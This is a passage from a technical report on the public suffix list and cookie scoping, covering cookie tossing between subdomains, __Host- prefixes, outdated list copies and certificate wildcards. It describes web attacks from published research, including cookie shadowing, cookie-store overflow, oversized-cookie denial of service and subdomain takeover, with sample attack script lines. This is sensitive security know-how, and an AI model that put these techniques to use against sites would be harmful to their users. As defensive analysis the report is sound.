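The github.io row shows the exception for a value equal to the requesting host. A public suffix can have its own website, which may need cookies. The browser accepts a cookie with that value but restricts it to the exact host, so none of the tenants receive it. This is close to the general exception that the Mozilla developer had suggested for www.ck. It permits less than a rule in the list, because only !www.ck lets the site share a cookie with shop.www.ck.

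In every other failed case, the browser drops the cookie instead of storing a narrower version. A site that requests too broad a domain therefore fails to keep its visitors logged in, and its developer may take some time to find out why.

### A Domain value above the host's own suffix

The written test checks whether the Domain value is itself a public suffix but fails to check whether the value lies above the requesting host's suffix.

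Suppose the owner of example.com rents out names under apps.example.com and has added apps.example.com to the private section. A tenant's server at alice.apps.example.com sends a cookie with Domain=example.com. Here example.com is not a public suffix, because the list contains com and apps.example.com but not example.com. The host ends with .example.com, so it domain-matches example.com. A browser that followed the text literally would store the cookie and send it to bob.apps.example.com, which belongs to another tenant.

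A browser can close the gap by comparing registrable domains. The requesting host's registrable domain is alice.apps.example.com and the Domain value's is example.com, so the browser should refuse the cookie because they differ. Chromium's guide describes working out registrable domains to decide which hosts may share cookies, which suggests that at least one major browser is stricter than the standard here. A programmer who copies the standard's steps into another tool would also copy the gap.

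### The check when the browser sends a cookie

A cookie that was acceptable when the browser stored it may later become too broad. For example, newhost.com might start renting out subdomains in January but join the public suffix list only in June. In March, alice.newhost.com could set a cookie for newhost.com, and the browser would accept it because the list had no rule for newhost.com yet. If browsers consulted the list only when storing cookies, they would keep sending Alice's cookie to the other tenants until it expired, even after receiving the new rule.

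Bingler and colleagues therefore have the browser check the list again before each request. The browser sends a host-only cookie if the destination is identical to the stored host. It sends any other cookie only if the destination domain-matches the stored domain and the stored domain is not currently a public suffix. Alice's cookie fails the last condition once the browser has the June rule. Changes to the list don't affect host-only cookies, because each is limited to one exact host.

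This second check can correct for a late entry, but only once the browser updates its copy of the list. It cannot undo the disclosure of any cookie that the browser sent to another tenant between March and June.

The newer draft by van Kesteren and Hofmann relaxes the requirement slightly. Its formal conditions for sending a cookie no longer include the suffix test. In a note, they write instead that the browser SHOULD NOT return such a cookie, and add that they should probably move this work to when the suffix list changes. That would make sense technically, since a browser could delete every affected cookie once per update instead of repeating the test with each request.

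### A check that depends on configuration

All these suffix checks apply only to programs configured to make them. Bingler and colleagues begin the storage test with the condition that the browser "is configured to reject 'public suffixes'", and the sending test has a similar condition. A program not configured this way can accept a cookie for co.uk from any site under co.uk and still follow the standard. Domain-matching alone does not prevent this, because shop.example.co.uk ends with .co.uk.

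Van Kesteren and Hofmann make the choice more visible by giving their procedure for storing a cookie a yes-or-no setting that determines whether a cookie for a public suffix may reach more than one host. They let developers of non-browser programs choose the value, and they expect other specifications to build on the procedure and supply the details for browsers.

The difference matters because command-line tools and programming libraries, which van Kesteren and Hofmann list alongside browsers, also receive cookies. An AI agent that calls a website through such a library has only the suffix protection its programmers chose to build in, and they may not have built in any.

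### The status of the revised standard

The IESG approved the revision as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track, on 2 December 2025. According to its notice, participation was broad, especially among people who implement cookies, and there was no particular controversy. The RFC Editor still has to prepare the text and give it a number before it is published.

The approved revision of RFC 6265, known by its working name "6265bis", does not appear to have been published as an RFC. The working copy that Bingler and colleagues maintain still has no RFC number. When van Kesteren and Hofmann issued their latest draft on 21 May 2026, they said it would replace RFC 6265 and "6265bis". They would presumably have used the revision's RFC number if it had one.

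Their draft comes from the same working group and is also intended to become a Proposed Standard, but the IESG has not yet considered it. It reorganises the rules so that browser specifications can call individual procedures, such as those for storing and retrieving cookies. It makes no substantive change to how browsers treat a new cookie whose Domain value is a public suffix. The browser makes the cookie host-only if that value equals the requesting host and refuses it otherwise.

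## Cookie tossing between subdomains and the return to exact hosts, 2013 to 2026

The public suffix check protects sites from each other only where the list marks a boundary between them. Within one registrable domain, any subdomain can set a cookie for the parent domain, and the browser then sends it to the parent and all its subdomains. Security researchers call this cookie tossing. It matters little if one careful owner runs every subdomain, but GitHub had given its customers subdomains of github.com. In April 2013 it moved all the customers' websites to github.io, and GitHub's *Yummy cookies across domains* describes the attack that sped up the move.

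### Two cookies with one name

GitHub Pages, the company's website hosting service, gave each customer a name such as alice.github.com. Customers could put their own scripts on their pages. GitHub's main site, github.com, kept visitors logged in with a cookie like this one, shown without its expiry date:

`Set-Cookie: _session=THIS_IS_A_SESSION_TOKEN; path=/; secure; HttpOnly`

The header has no Domain attribute, so the cookie was host-only and browsers never sent it to alice.github.com. A customer's page could not read it. But a script on that page could set a second cookie with the same name:

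`document.cookie = "_session=EVIL_SESSION_TOKEN; Path=/; Domain=.github.com"`

The browser accepted this because alice.github.com is within github.com, which was not a public suffix. On the visitor's next request to github.com, the browser sent both:

`Cookie: logged_in=yes; _session=EVIL_SESSION_TOKEN; _session=THIS_IS_A_SESSION_TOKEN`

The server received two values under one name and could not tell which host had set each one. GitHub read cookies with a library called Rack, which took the first value.

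GitHub wrote that browsers could send the two cookies in any order. The cookie standard does recommend an order, with longer paths first and older cookies first among paths of equal length, but servers are not supposed to rely on it. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Cookies Lack Integrity*, found that every major browser except Safari followed the recommendation. Most of the popular web languages and frameworks they tested return only one value for a duplicate name. Python's standard library returns the last value, and the others in that group return the first.

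An attacker can usually get the server to use the false cookie by giving it a longer path than the real one, which moves it to the front of the Cookie header. The Path attribute can't keep a false cookie out, because a host may set a cookie for any path.

Zheng and colleagues call this shadowing. They distinguish it from overwriting, in which the attacker replaces a cookie that has the same name, domain and path. Making a cookie host-only prevents a sibling subdomain from reading or overwriting it, but not from shadowing it.

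### GitHub's temporary repairs

GitHub had long planned the move. Then the security researcher Egor Homakov published a working attack that could log users out, so GitHub needed some protection for the few weeks until the move was complete.

GitHub's server could not identify which `_session` cookie was false, but it could detect when a request contained two. It then redirected the browser to the same URL and added a Set-Cookie header for an empty `_session` cookie, with the path /, the domain .github.com and an expiry date in 1970.

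Setting a cookie's expiry date in the past deletes it. The Domain attribute limited the deletion to the tossed cookie, so the browser repeated its request with only the real cookie, without the visitor noticing.

GitHub expected attackers to find ways around this, such as setting the false cookie for a narrower path like /notifications. A server can delete a cookie only by naming the path it was set with, so GitHub's header had no effect and the browser got stuck in a redirect loop. GitHub therefore sent a deletion header for every level of the requested path, which meant five headers for /libgit2/libgit2/pull/1457.

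An attacker could also disguise the cookie's name. In `_%73ession`, `%73` is an encoded letter s. The browser treats this as a different name from `_session`, but Rack decoded it and saw two cookies called `_session`. Deleting `_session` then left the false one in place. GitHub had to read the names before Rack decoded them and delete each cookie under the spelling the browser had stored. Zheng and colleagues found similar problems in other server software. PHP also decodes cookie names, and ASP and ASP.NET ignore the difference between capital and small letters.

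### Overflowing the browser's cookie store

GitHub could not repair the last variant at all. Browsers limit the number of cookies they keep for a domain, and GitHub gave the limit as 180 in Chrome and 150 in Firefox. Chrome counted cookies from github.com and its subdomains together and kept the newest, whatever their attributes. A script on a customer's page could use this in three steps:

1. It sets 180 cookies for .github.com, which push out all the older ones, including the real session cookie.
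2. It expires those 180 cookies, which leaves the store empty.
3. It sets one false `_session` cookie for .github.com.

The server now receives a single `_session` cookie. It has no duplicate to detect and no attributes to inspect.

GitHub believed that Firefox resisted this attack because it stored parent and subdomain cookies separately. Two years later, Zheng and colleagues tested Firefox and found that it also applied its cookie limit to the whole registrable domain.

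The revised cookie standard by Bingler and colleagues makes an overflow a little harder. When a browser has too many cookies for one domain, it discards those without the Secure attribute first. But a script on an encrypted page can mark its own cookies Secure, so an attacker with HTTPS can still cause an overflow. Bingler and colleagues also warn that servers should not rely on browsers to keep any cookie.

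### What the move to github.io changed

The new domain protected GitHub's own site straight away, because alice.github.io is not within github.com and so can't set cookies for it.

The move to github.io protects customers from each other only because github.io is on the public suffix list. Without that entry, Alice could toss cookies to bob.github.io, just as she once could to GitHub.

GitHub could in theory have kept Pages sites on github.com and added that domain to the public suffix list, but its own subdomains would then have been unable to share cookies.

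### Denial of service on a shared pages domain

An attacker can make sites unreachable without knowing the name of anyone's session cookie. Moritz30 (2017), in *HackerOne reported issue*, demonstrated this on GitLab Pages, a similar hosting service that companies can run on their own domains. A script on one page set 98 cookies for the shared parent domain, each about 4,000 characters long. The browser then attached nearly 400 KB of cookies to requests for any site under that domain.

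Servers reject headers that are too long. According to van Kesteren and Hofmann, many popular servers have a default limit of 8 KiB, which three of these cookies would exceed. A visitor who opened the hostile page could not reach any site under the parent domain until they cleared their cookies.

GitLab replied that gitlab.io was already on the public suffix list, so the attack should work only on custom domains and on other companies' installations that had not listed their pages domain. Moritz30 mostly agreed but had just made the attack work on gitlab.io in Firefox for Android, which neither side explained.

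### Giving the attacker part of a session

GitHub described cookie tossing as worrying but not critical, because it could only annoy users or help with phishing. That may have been true of GitHub's site, but on other sites an attacker can do more by tossing a valid session cookie from their own account.

The attacker can choose that cookie's path so that it affects only a few requests. If it affected every request, the victim would probably notice the wrong name at the top of the page. Bingler and colleagues point out that signing the cookie doesn't help, because the attacker's cookie is genuine and its signature is valid.

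Zheng and colleagues tried this on large websites with their own test accounts. Gmail loaded its chat panel from different addresses than the mail, so they injected five session cookies for each of five paths. The victim's mailbox then appeared with the attacker's chat panel, where the attacker could impersonate the victim's friends.

The researchers redirected a deposit on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site. A customer adding money to an account first enters an amount, and the site creates a transaction number that the customer's bank later uses to confirm the payment. The researchers shadowed the session cookie only for the request that creates this number, so JD.com tied the payment to the attacker's account. The bank's page showed a meaningless number, and nothing looked wrong to the customer.

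The researchers injected the cookies by acting as an attacker on an open wireless network, who can forge an unencrypted response from a subdomain. Their results show what a false cookie can do once it is in the browser, but not that an ordinary customer of these sites could have put it there.

In a later case, Ward (2024), in *Hijacking OAUTH flows via Cookie Tossing*, acted as an ordinary customer of Gitpod, which runs programming environments for its users on subdomains of gitpod.io. A script in one of these environments tossed Ward's own Gitpod session cookie into the browser of a victim who opened his link. He limited the cookie to two paths that Gitpod used when connecting an account to a code-hosting service, so the victim stayed logged in and saw nothing unusual. If the victim later connected a code-hosting account, Gitpod attached it to Ward's Gitpod account instead, and he could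 then read and change the victim's code.

Gitpod fixed the flaw within a week. The SameSite attribute had not prevented it, because browsers treat requests between subdomains of gitpod.io as same-site. Ward adds that cookie tossing can't affect applications that keep the session in an Authorization header, since browsers don't attach that header automatically. A credential proxy does, but for a fixed API key, the operator, not a host, supplies the value.

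### Shared domains that the list did not separate

Among the million most popular websites, Zheng and colleagues also identified 45 domains that companies divided among unrelated customers. The public suffix list contained 13 of them, ten of which belonged to Google. The other 32 lacked the list's protection, and at least four of those, including weebly.com and myshopify.com, let customers run their own code.

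The researchers did the same for content delivery networks (CDNs), which store copies of other sites' files on servers around the world. The list contained two of 28 shared CDN domains. The researchers were able to open accounts on 13 and tried to block one test customer's file by setting 72 KB of cookies from another test customer's file. This worked on every domain except cloudfront.net, which was on the list.

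Two of the vulnerable companies, CacheFly and KeyCDN, had tried to prevent this by removing Set-Cookie headers from customers' responses, but scripts could still set cookies.

Another, Fastly, was vulnerable even though its suffix, global.prod.fastly.net, was on the list. Fastly built each customer's host name by putting the customer's own domain in front of that suffix, as in foo.com.global.prod.fastly.net. This made com.global.prod.fastly.net the registrable domain for every customer with a .com name. The list entry was correct, but it didn't separate these customers because their host names had one label too many.

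### Hijacked subdomains

A suffix entry doesn't help an organisation that owns the whole registrable domain but has lost control of one of its subdomains. For example, a company might point shop.example.com at an outside shop service, later cancel the service, and forget to delete the DNS record. If the service doesn't check who owns a name, a stranger can open an account there and claim shop.example.com, which is called a subdomain takeover.

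Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues (2021), in *Can I Take Your Subdomain?*, searched for such openings in 50,000 of the most popular domains. From public records, certificates and other sources they collected 26 million subdomains and followed each one's DNS records to see where it led. Their scanner then tested for three faults:

- The record leads to a domain that has expired and is for sale.
- The record leads to an outside service where nobody has claimed the name.
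- The record leads to an address at a cloud provider that no longer seems to be in use, so another customer might obtain it.

They found exploitable subdomains at 887 sites, or about 1.8 per cent, including cnn.com, harvard.edu and cisco.com. The third test is less certain than the other two, since an address that does not respond may still belong to someone.

Wildcards in DNS made some takeovers easier. If a company points *.example.com at a hosting service, every unused name under example.com leads there, and on some services a stranger could claim evil.example.com. Other services redirected visitors from a site's www name to its main name, yet let a different customer claim the www name. Squarcina and colleagues report that Shopify stopped allowing this in April 2021.

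Some domain owners hand out subdomains without thinking of it as hosting. A few universities gave every device on eduroam, a shared academic wireless network, a name under the university's main domain. FreeDNS, which lets people point names at their own machines, offered 52,443 domains to about 3.4 million active users. None of those domains was on the public suffix list.

What an attacker can do to a cookie depends on what the hijacked subdomain lets them control. Squarcina and colleagues distinguish, among other things, between running scripts and reading or changing HTTP headers:

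| Cookie set by another host in the domain | Needed to read it | Needed to shadow it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared through Domain | Scripts or headers | Scripts or headers |
| Shared through Domain, with HttpOnly | Headers | Scripts or headers |
| Host-only | Not possible | Scripts or headers |

If a shared cookie is also Secure, the attacker needs HTTPS to read it. Shadowing is possible in every row, which makes a cookie's integrity harder to protect than its confidentiality.

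The difference between scripts and headers also matters for API keys, because a credential proxy usually puts the key in a header. According to a table on the project's website, *Exploring Same-Site Attacks in the Modern Web*, someone who takes over a subdomain hosted at GitHub can run scripts there but can't read headers. On ngrok, which connects a public name to a program on the user's machine, they can do both. The attacker could therefore read a key that a proxy sent to the ngrok subdomain, but not one sent to the GitHub subdomain.

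### The `__Host-` prefix

Zheng and colleagues proposed that browsers prevent shadowing by sending only one cookie for each name, preferring Secure cookies and then those with the narrowest domain. This seemed unlikely to break many sites. They visited the 100,000 most popular domains, and of the 48,039 that set cookies, only 570 used the same cookie name with different domains or paths. However, they called their compatibility tests preliminary, and the revised standard still has browsers send every matching cookie.

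The standard puts the protection in the cookie's name instead. The name is one of the two things a browser returns to the server, so it can carry information that the attributes can't. A browser that follows the standard accepts a cookie whose name starts with `__Host-` only if the cookie has the Secure attribute, has no Domain attribute and has its Path set to /. It also has to come over a secure connection. The browser accepts this header:

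`Set-Cookie: __Host-SID=12345; Secure; Path=/`

It rejects this one, because of the Domain attribute:

`Set-Cookie: __Host-SID=12345; Secure; Domain=site.example; Path=/`

Suppose an attacker who controls foo.site.example tries to set a cookie called `__Host-SID` for bar.site.example. The cookie would need Domain=site.example to reach bar.site.example, but the browser rejects a `__Host-` cookie that has a Domain attribute. Without the attribute, the browser accepts the cookie but returns it only to foo.site.example. So if bar.site.example receives a `__Host-SID` cookie, that cookie was set on bar.site.example. An ordinary host-only cookie has the same narrow scope, but the server can't tell that it is host-only when the browser sends it back.

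The fixed path prevents the other form of shadowing, in which a page on the same host sets a second cookie with the same name but a different path. Every cookie with the `__Host-` prefix has the path /, so a host can have only one for each name, and a new one replaces the old. The prefix does not separate services on different ports of the same host.

The server must accept the session only under the full prefixed name, and it must read that name exactly as the browser sent it. Otherwise GitHub's encoding problem could return. A browser would not recognise `__%48ost-SID` as a prefixed name, but a server that decodes %48 as H would. Bingler and colleagues require browsers to close two similar gaps. Browsers must ignore capitalisation when they check for a prefix, because some servers do. They must also refuse a cookie that has no name and a value starting with `__Host-`, because the browser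 would send only the value, which would look like a prefixed cookie to the server.

An attacker on a sibling subdomain can still overflow the browser's cookie store and delete a `__Host-` cookie, but can't replace it with a false one, so the victim is only logged out. Attacks that use oversized cookies under other names also still work, so the prefix would not have helped GitLab's users. A site also can't use the prefix for a login cookie shared by www.example.com and account.example.com.

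### Support for the prefixes

The major browsers had adopted `__Host-` before the command-line tool curl did, according to curl's *cookie*, the code change that added it. The same change added `__Secure-`, a weaker prefix that requires only the Secure attribute, so a sibling subdomain with HTTPS can still set the cookie. Both prefixes are in the revision that the IESG approved in December 2025. Websites have been slower to adopt `__Host-`, and Ward describes its use as rare.

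Neither prefix shows whether a server or a script set the cookie. An attacker's script running on bar.site.example itself can set a valid `__Host-` cookie there. Van Kesteren and Hofmann's draft adds two prefixes for this case. `__Http-` requires the Secure and HttpOnly attributes, and a script can't set an HttpOnly cookie. `__Host-Http-` also requires everything `__Host-` does.

In June 2025, Weiss planned to ship `__Http-` in Chrome 140 (*Intent to Implement and Ship*, 2025). Firefox added `__Http-` and a combined prefix, then spelled `__HostHttp-`, in July, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 140 introduces http cookie prefix to combat client side security threats*. In August, yoav asked Firefox to add a hyphen to the combined prefix so that servers could start using it before every browser supported it (*Rename the __HostHttp- cookie prefix to __Host-Http-*). Because the new spelling starts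 with `__Host-`, a browser that doesn't recognize `__Host-Http-` still applies the `__Host-` conditions, whereas it would have applied none under the old spelling. Firefox made the change in version 144 and also approved it for versions 143 and 142.0.1.

WebKit (2025), which develops Safari's browser engine, received proposed code for the new prefixes in July and August 2025. In August 2026, *Cookie security*, a guide from the security vendor CentralCSP, still listed them as experimental and available in Chrome and Firefox but not in Safari.

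## Outdated copies and missing entries in the public suffix list, 2014 to 2026

The `__Host-` prefix works without the public suffix list, but cookies shared across a site's subdomains still depend on the list, as do many programs unrelated to cookies. In each case, a program separates one github.io site from another only if its copy of the list contains github.io and it applies the list correctly. A copy may lack an entry because the copy is old or because the domain's owner never requested one.

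### Why copies go out of date

Few programs read the list directly from its source. *Present and Future of the Public Suffix List* (2023), a report by M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email and messaging abuse, explains that the project could not supply regular downloads to even a small fraction of the internet's billions of users. Developers therefore download the list once and build it into their software, so a user's copy changes only when the developer releases a new version and the user installs it.

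Developers also want different things from the list. According to M3AAWG, some want every suffix, however obscure, while others are short of space and would accept only the popular ones. Some have to review each new copy before they ship it, so they would prefer a list that rarely changes and have a reason to keep using an old copy even if they understand the risk.

An old copy of the list handles a new top-level domain fairly well because of the default rule, according to Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses*. But the rule doesn't help when a company opens a hosting service under an ending that the copy already contains. A program with a copy from before GitHub's entry applies the rule for io and treats Alice's and Bob's sites as one site, without reporting an error.

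### Old copies in open-source projects

McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at the Privacy Harms of the Public Suffix List*, measured how common this is. They searched public projects on GitHub for files named public_suffix_list.dat, found 273 projects that used the list, and examined each one to see where its copy came from:

| How the project gets the list | Projects | Share |
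|---|---|---|
| A fixed copy with no automatic update | 68 | 24.9% |
| Automatic updates, with a stored copy as a fallback | 35 | 12.8% |
| Through another library | 170 | 62.3% |

Of the 68 projects with a fixed copy, 43 used it in normal operation and nearly all the rest used it only in tests. The fixed copies had a median age of 825 days. The fallback copies had a median age of 915 days, which does no harm as long as updates succeed, but some programs carry on without an error when an update fails. Of the 35 projects with automatic updates, 24 fetched the list only when a developer built the program, so an installed version could still go out of date.

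To estimate the effect, the researchers used a July 2022 web crawl with 498 million requests and worked out which site each host name belonged to under every version of the list since March 2007. They counted a host name as misjudged if an old version put it in a different site from the October 2022 version. Between them, the 43 projects lacked 1,313 suffixes, which affected 50,750 host names in the crawl.

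Some of the projects with a fixed copy in normal use were:

| Project | Age of copy in days | Host names misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Yubico/python-fido2 | 188 | 1 |
| SAP/SapMachine | 376 | 3,966 |
| mallardduck/php-whois-client | 657 | 9,232 |
| sleuthkit/autopsy | 746 | 21,494 |
| bitwarden/server | 1,596 | 36,326 |

Some security tools also ship with old copies of the public suffix list, including Bitwarden, a password manager, and Autopsy, a digital forensics tool meant for police use.

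An outdated copy can be nearly harmless for months and then become badly wrong when a single large service joins the list. Errors more than double between copies 657 and 746 days old, and most of that jump probably comes from one missing entry, myshopify.com, which covers 7,848 host names in the crawl. The study found 23 projects in normal use without that entry, which matches the number of projects it lists with copies at least 746 days old.

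Another missing suffix was r.appspot.com, with 3,194 host names. Google's appspot.com had been on the list for years, but without a rule for r.appspot.com, the algorithm gives every name under it the same registrable domain, r.appspot.com. Fastly's customers had the same problem in 2015.

These figures measure exposure, and nobody knows how many of the errors led to an attack. The search missed closed-source programs, projects hosted elsewhere and copies under other file names, so there are certainly more outdated copies than it found. But a wrong boundary does little damage in a program that uses the list only to sort a menu. The researchers tried to notify the 43 projects, so some may have updated their copies since.

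### Copies in use in 2026

The operating system Debian packages the list separately so that programs can share one copy. According to Debian's *publicsuffix*, the package's tracking page, the newest list on 17 November 2026 was three days old. Debian's own releases had these:

| Debian release | Date of its list |
|---|---|
| Testing and unstable | 7 October 2026 |
| Stable | 28 March 2025 |
| Oldstable | 9 February 2023 |

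The list in Debian's stable release, which Debian recommends for ordinary use, was more than 19 months behind. It therefore lacks, for example, a batch of submissions from Amazon's cloud business and a section for the website builder Wix. Cygwin's *Updated* (2026), a release announcement for a collection of Unix tools for Windows, includes both among the changes of January 2026. Debian's unstable release, where new packages arrive first, also went from October 2023 to November 2024 without a new copy of the list.

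A machine may hold several copies of the public suffix list, of different ages. Debian distributes a mail library whose source code includes its own copy of Mozilla's list, in addition to the shared package that provides the list. Go programs can take the list from a library, and version 0.55.0 of that library contains the list of 6 February 2026. A program built with that version keeps the February list until someone rebuilds it with a newer version of the library.

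Online services keep copies too, and the owner of a new entry can't easily find out which copies include it. On the support forum of Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, lina asked why the service still didn't recognise a domain that had joined the list about two weeks earlier. The answer was that Let's Encrypt didn't update its copy with every release of its server software. In *Browser Public suffixes list*, a mailing-list discussion from August 2022, someone who had got an entry into Mozilla's list and Chromium was "totally in the dark" about Safari. The reply was that the default rule should already cover that suffix, because it was a top-level domain.

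A program that downloads the list when it starts avoids old copies but depends on the network. When magicberbere ran the login software SuperTokens on a private network without internet access, it produced an error at start-up because it could not fetch the list. A credential proxy on a closed network would have the same problem, so its developers have to decide what it does when an update fails.

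### Why some shared domains stay off the list

The Public Suffix List's maintainers refuse requests for private entries from anyone but the domain's owner. A tenant or security researcher who discovers that strangers share a domain can only try to persuade the owner to apply.

Many owners have a good reason not to add an entry. If a company rents out names under the same domain as its own website, an entry would separate the tenants but would also stop the company from sharing a login cookie across its own hosts. Moving the tenants to a new domain, as GitHub did, avoids this but changes every tenant's address, and customers who use a tenant's API would have to update their programs.

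Mistaken entries are also hard to undo. Public Suffix List's *mirroring publicsuffix/list*, an older copy of the project's files, warns applicants that removals have the lowest priority and that the volunteers can't control when browsers pick up a change. A company that breaks its own logins by adding a domain to the list may wait a long time before they work again for everyone. If it never applies, its customers are less safe, but it may not notice any problem.

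An API provider probably has even less reason to apply for an entry. An entry mainly protects cookies and other browser data, and an API that takes a key in a header may not use cookies at all. In that case, its tenants gain little from an entry and are unlikely to ask for one. The list therefore probably covers website hosting better than API hosting, which makes it less useful for checking where API keys may go.

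Small operators may be unable to get an entry because the maintainers generally decline small, experimental or short-term projects. The older copy of their guidance mentions fewer than 2,000 stakeholders as a possible reason for rejection. In *is-a.bot*, a thread on Vercel's support forum, the operator of a free subdomain service asked the hosting company to treat is-a.bot as a public suffix before the maintainers had approved it. The operator later wrote that an application needed about 3,000 users. A size limit saves the volunteers work, but people who share a small domain need protection from each other as much as those on a large one.

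The table shows the status of a few domains, with dates where available. The October 2022 entries come from the newest list that McQuistin and colleagues used.

| Domain | Who has names under it | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| myshopify.com | Shops that use Shopify | No in 2015, yes by October 2022 |
| digitaloceanspaces.com | Customers of DigitalOcean's storage service | Yes by October 2022 |
| netlify.app | Customers of the web host Netlify | Yes by October 2022 |
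| google.com | Google | No in 2023 |
| github.com | GitHub | No |
| is-a.bot | Anyone who asks for a free name | No, when its operator wrote to Vercel |

The list correctly omits google.com and github.com because one company controls the names under each, but it omitted is-a.bot only because the maintainers had not added it yet. A program that looks up all three gets the same kind of answer for each, so it can't tell a correct omission from a missing entry.

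### Programs that leave out or misapply the list

Even a current and complete public suffix list protects only the programs that consult it. Go's standard library includes a cookie jar, which stores cookies for programs that make web requests, but the jar doesn't use the list by default. According to Go's documentation, running without a list may be useful for testing but is not secure, because the server for foo.co.uk could then set a cookie for bar.co.uk. The list is in a separate library, so programmers have to know about the problem and add the list themselves.

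The command-line tool curl checked the list, but its check was case-sensitive. If a user requested a page from curl.co.uk, the server could set a cookie with Domain=co.UK. The suffix check did not match co.UK to co.uk, and the later comparison with the host name ignored case and accepted the cookie. This let the server set a supercookie for every site under co.uk. The curl project published the flaw as CVE-2023-46218 in December 2023 and fixed it in version 8.5.0. The list's algorithm avoids the problem by converting everything to lower case first, but tests that use only lower-case names would not detect a program that skips this step.

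M3AAWG notes that programs also differ in how they interpret wildcard and exception rules, and some may not use them at all. Others leave out the private section. When Mozilla described the list's uses, Chrome ignored private entries when handling malware warnings. If a user chose to continue to a suspicious site, Chrome remembered the choice for the whole registrable domain, so without the private section, a choice made for alice.github.io would cover every site under github.io.

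Chrome's developers had the opposite problem with a warning about deceptive host names. The warning also ignored the private section, and it repeatedly gave false alarms for sites under a few privately run suffixes that look like a country's official ones. In response, Chromium's *[Lookalikes] Treat some private registries as public* made the warning treat two of those suffixes as public. Mozilla describes the general difficulty as entries that need to be "in" for one use and "out" for another.

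### Requests that had nothing to do with cookies

Once other companies began to use the list, domain owners began to apply for entries for reasons unrelated to their tenants' safety. The largest known surge in applications came in April 2021, when Apple was introducing privacy rules that limited how much advertisers could learn from clicks for each site. Apple used the public suffix list to decide what counted as one site, so all the shops under a platform's domain shared one limit unless the platform had an entry.

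Facebook told advertisers that it would follow the public suffix list for domain verification, so a shop could verify its own subdomain if the platform's domain was on the list. Vumetric's *Mozilla flooded with requests after Apple privacy changes hit Facebook* (2021) reports that shop owners then flooded the list's maintainers with requests. An entry might have improved a platform's advertising figures, but it would also have changed how cookies worked across the whole platform.

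On 23 April 2021 the Public Suffix List's maintainers announced that they were not approving such workarounds and were discussing the matter with Facebook. Their application form later required applicants to declare any outside limits they hoped to avoid, and to confirm that this was not the purpose of the request. The maintainers posted more notices in February 2023, when a change to Google's advertising service AdSense sent people to the project, and in May 2025, when Cloudflare's restrictions on adding subdomains to an account did the same.

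In the thread about is-a.bot, a volunteer accused Vercel of passing its support work to unpaid people in the same way. Vercel's representative replied that browsers won't separate sites on a domain that isn't on the public suffix list, so a hosting company has a security reason to follow it. Both have a point, since Vercel would hide a real risk if it treated sites on an unlisted domain as safely separated, but each company that follows the list increases the number of people who apply to be on it.

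In 2023, M3AAWG counted only one or two volunteers handling these requests, with no formal contract and no plan for who would take over if they stopped. It called for stable funding because nearly every browser depends on their work. Since July 2024, the maintainers have been emailing some owners to ask whether old entries are still needed, but they describe this as manual and "extremely low volume". The list may therefore also contain boundaries that no longer exist.

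Under the latest policy change, which took effect on 6 May 2026, applicants must use the project's template without altering or summarising it. The volunteer maintainers also tell applicants not to paste it into a GPT to generate the answers. If a request breaks these rules, the maintainers close it without acting on it. This may save them time, but it doesn't change how copies of the list reach other software.

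### What the maintainers say the list is not for

The maintainers write that the list is not "any indication of security or trust". In documentation that a volunteer quoted to Vercel, they add that the private section "infers ZERO security" because its entries come from the public. The volunteers check that an applicant controls the domain, but not whether the company keeps its tenants apart or looks after its servers.

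The public suffix list's maintainers warn developers not to use it to decide whether a domain name is valid. Registries add and remove top-level domains, so a program with an old copy of the list may reject a real name or accept one that no longer exists. The maintainers recommend checking DNS instead.

The Public Suffix List website includes among the list's known uses network firewalls that check wildcard rules for outgoing traffic. These firewalls reject *.github.io as too broad but allow *.github.com, which the website calls safe. The rejection is well supported, since GitHub itself asked for github.io to be listed. The approval depends on the absence of an entry for github.com and on what people happen to know about GitHub. Before April 2013, when customers still had their pages under github.com, the same test would have allowed *.github.com, because that domain was not on the list then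 either.

### SAC070 and boundaries in DNS

ICANN's security committee set up a group in 2014 to review how software uses public suffix lists. Two people from the list project took part. The group's work led to an advisory, SAC070, which Mozilla's wiki still recommends for its good practices, although it calls the advisory "slightly dated" and not entirely applicable to Mozilla's list. ICANN followed it in May 2020 with a guide for registries on maintaining their entries. ICANN (2020) says updating the list isn't difficult but requires a GitHub account and a reasonable knowledge of how to propose changes there.

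A more ambitious idea is to let domain owners publish their boundaries in DNS, where software could look them up as needed. The IETF's effort to design this is DBOUND, short for "Domain Boundaries". Andrew Sullivan, Jeff Hodges and John Levine published a draft describing the problem in February 2016. McQuistin and colleagues still cited it as work in progress in 2023, when they suggested DNS as a possible replacement for the list. M3AAWG also encouraged protocol designers to join the effort that year.

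M3AAWG gives speed as a major reason the list has not moved to DNS. A browser may need to check the list for every cookie, and it can check a local file without waiting for the network. DNS records would let an owner change a boundary without waiting for other companies to release new software, which would solve much of the problem that McQuistin and colleagues measured. But a company that never applies to add its shared domain to the list could just as easily fail to publish a DNS record.

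## How certificates and password managers apply suffix rules to wildcards and secrets

Cookies are an imperfect model for host rules, because a server proposes a cookie's scope, whereas an operator writes a host rule. Certificates and password managers are closer models. Certificates use the same wildcard notation as host rules, so a company can use one certificate for *.example.com on many hosts. Password managers do nearly the same job as a credential proxy, since they hold a person's secrets and decide which hosts may receive them.

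### One asterisk, one label

A server's certificate lists the host names for which it is valid, and a client compares them with the name it meant to reach. RFC 9525, the IETF's standard for this comparison, allows one asterisk in a listed name. The asterisk must be the whole leftmost label, and it stands for exactly one label. A certificate for *.example.com gives these results:

| Host name | Covered? | Reason |
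|---|---|---|
| api.example.com | Yes | The asterisk stands for "api" |
| example.com | No | The asterisk has no label to stand for |
| v2.api.example.com | No | The asterisk would have to stand for two labels |

A cookie with Domain=example.com would go to all three hosts. DNS wildcards are also broader than certificate wildcards, because the asterisk in a DNS wildcard can stand for several labels.

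The one-label limit on wildcards reduces the risk of what the IETF describes as vouching for "rogue or buggy hosts". Whoever holds the private key for a *.example.com certificate can pose as any host one level below example.com, including hosts created after the certificate was issued, but not as v2.api.example.com. The limit doesn't stop a *.co.uk certificate from covering unrelated businesses, because their names are one label below co.uk. The IETF leaves that problem outside its standard, so certificate authorities and browsers have to deal with it.

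### What a certificate authority must check

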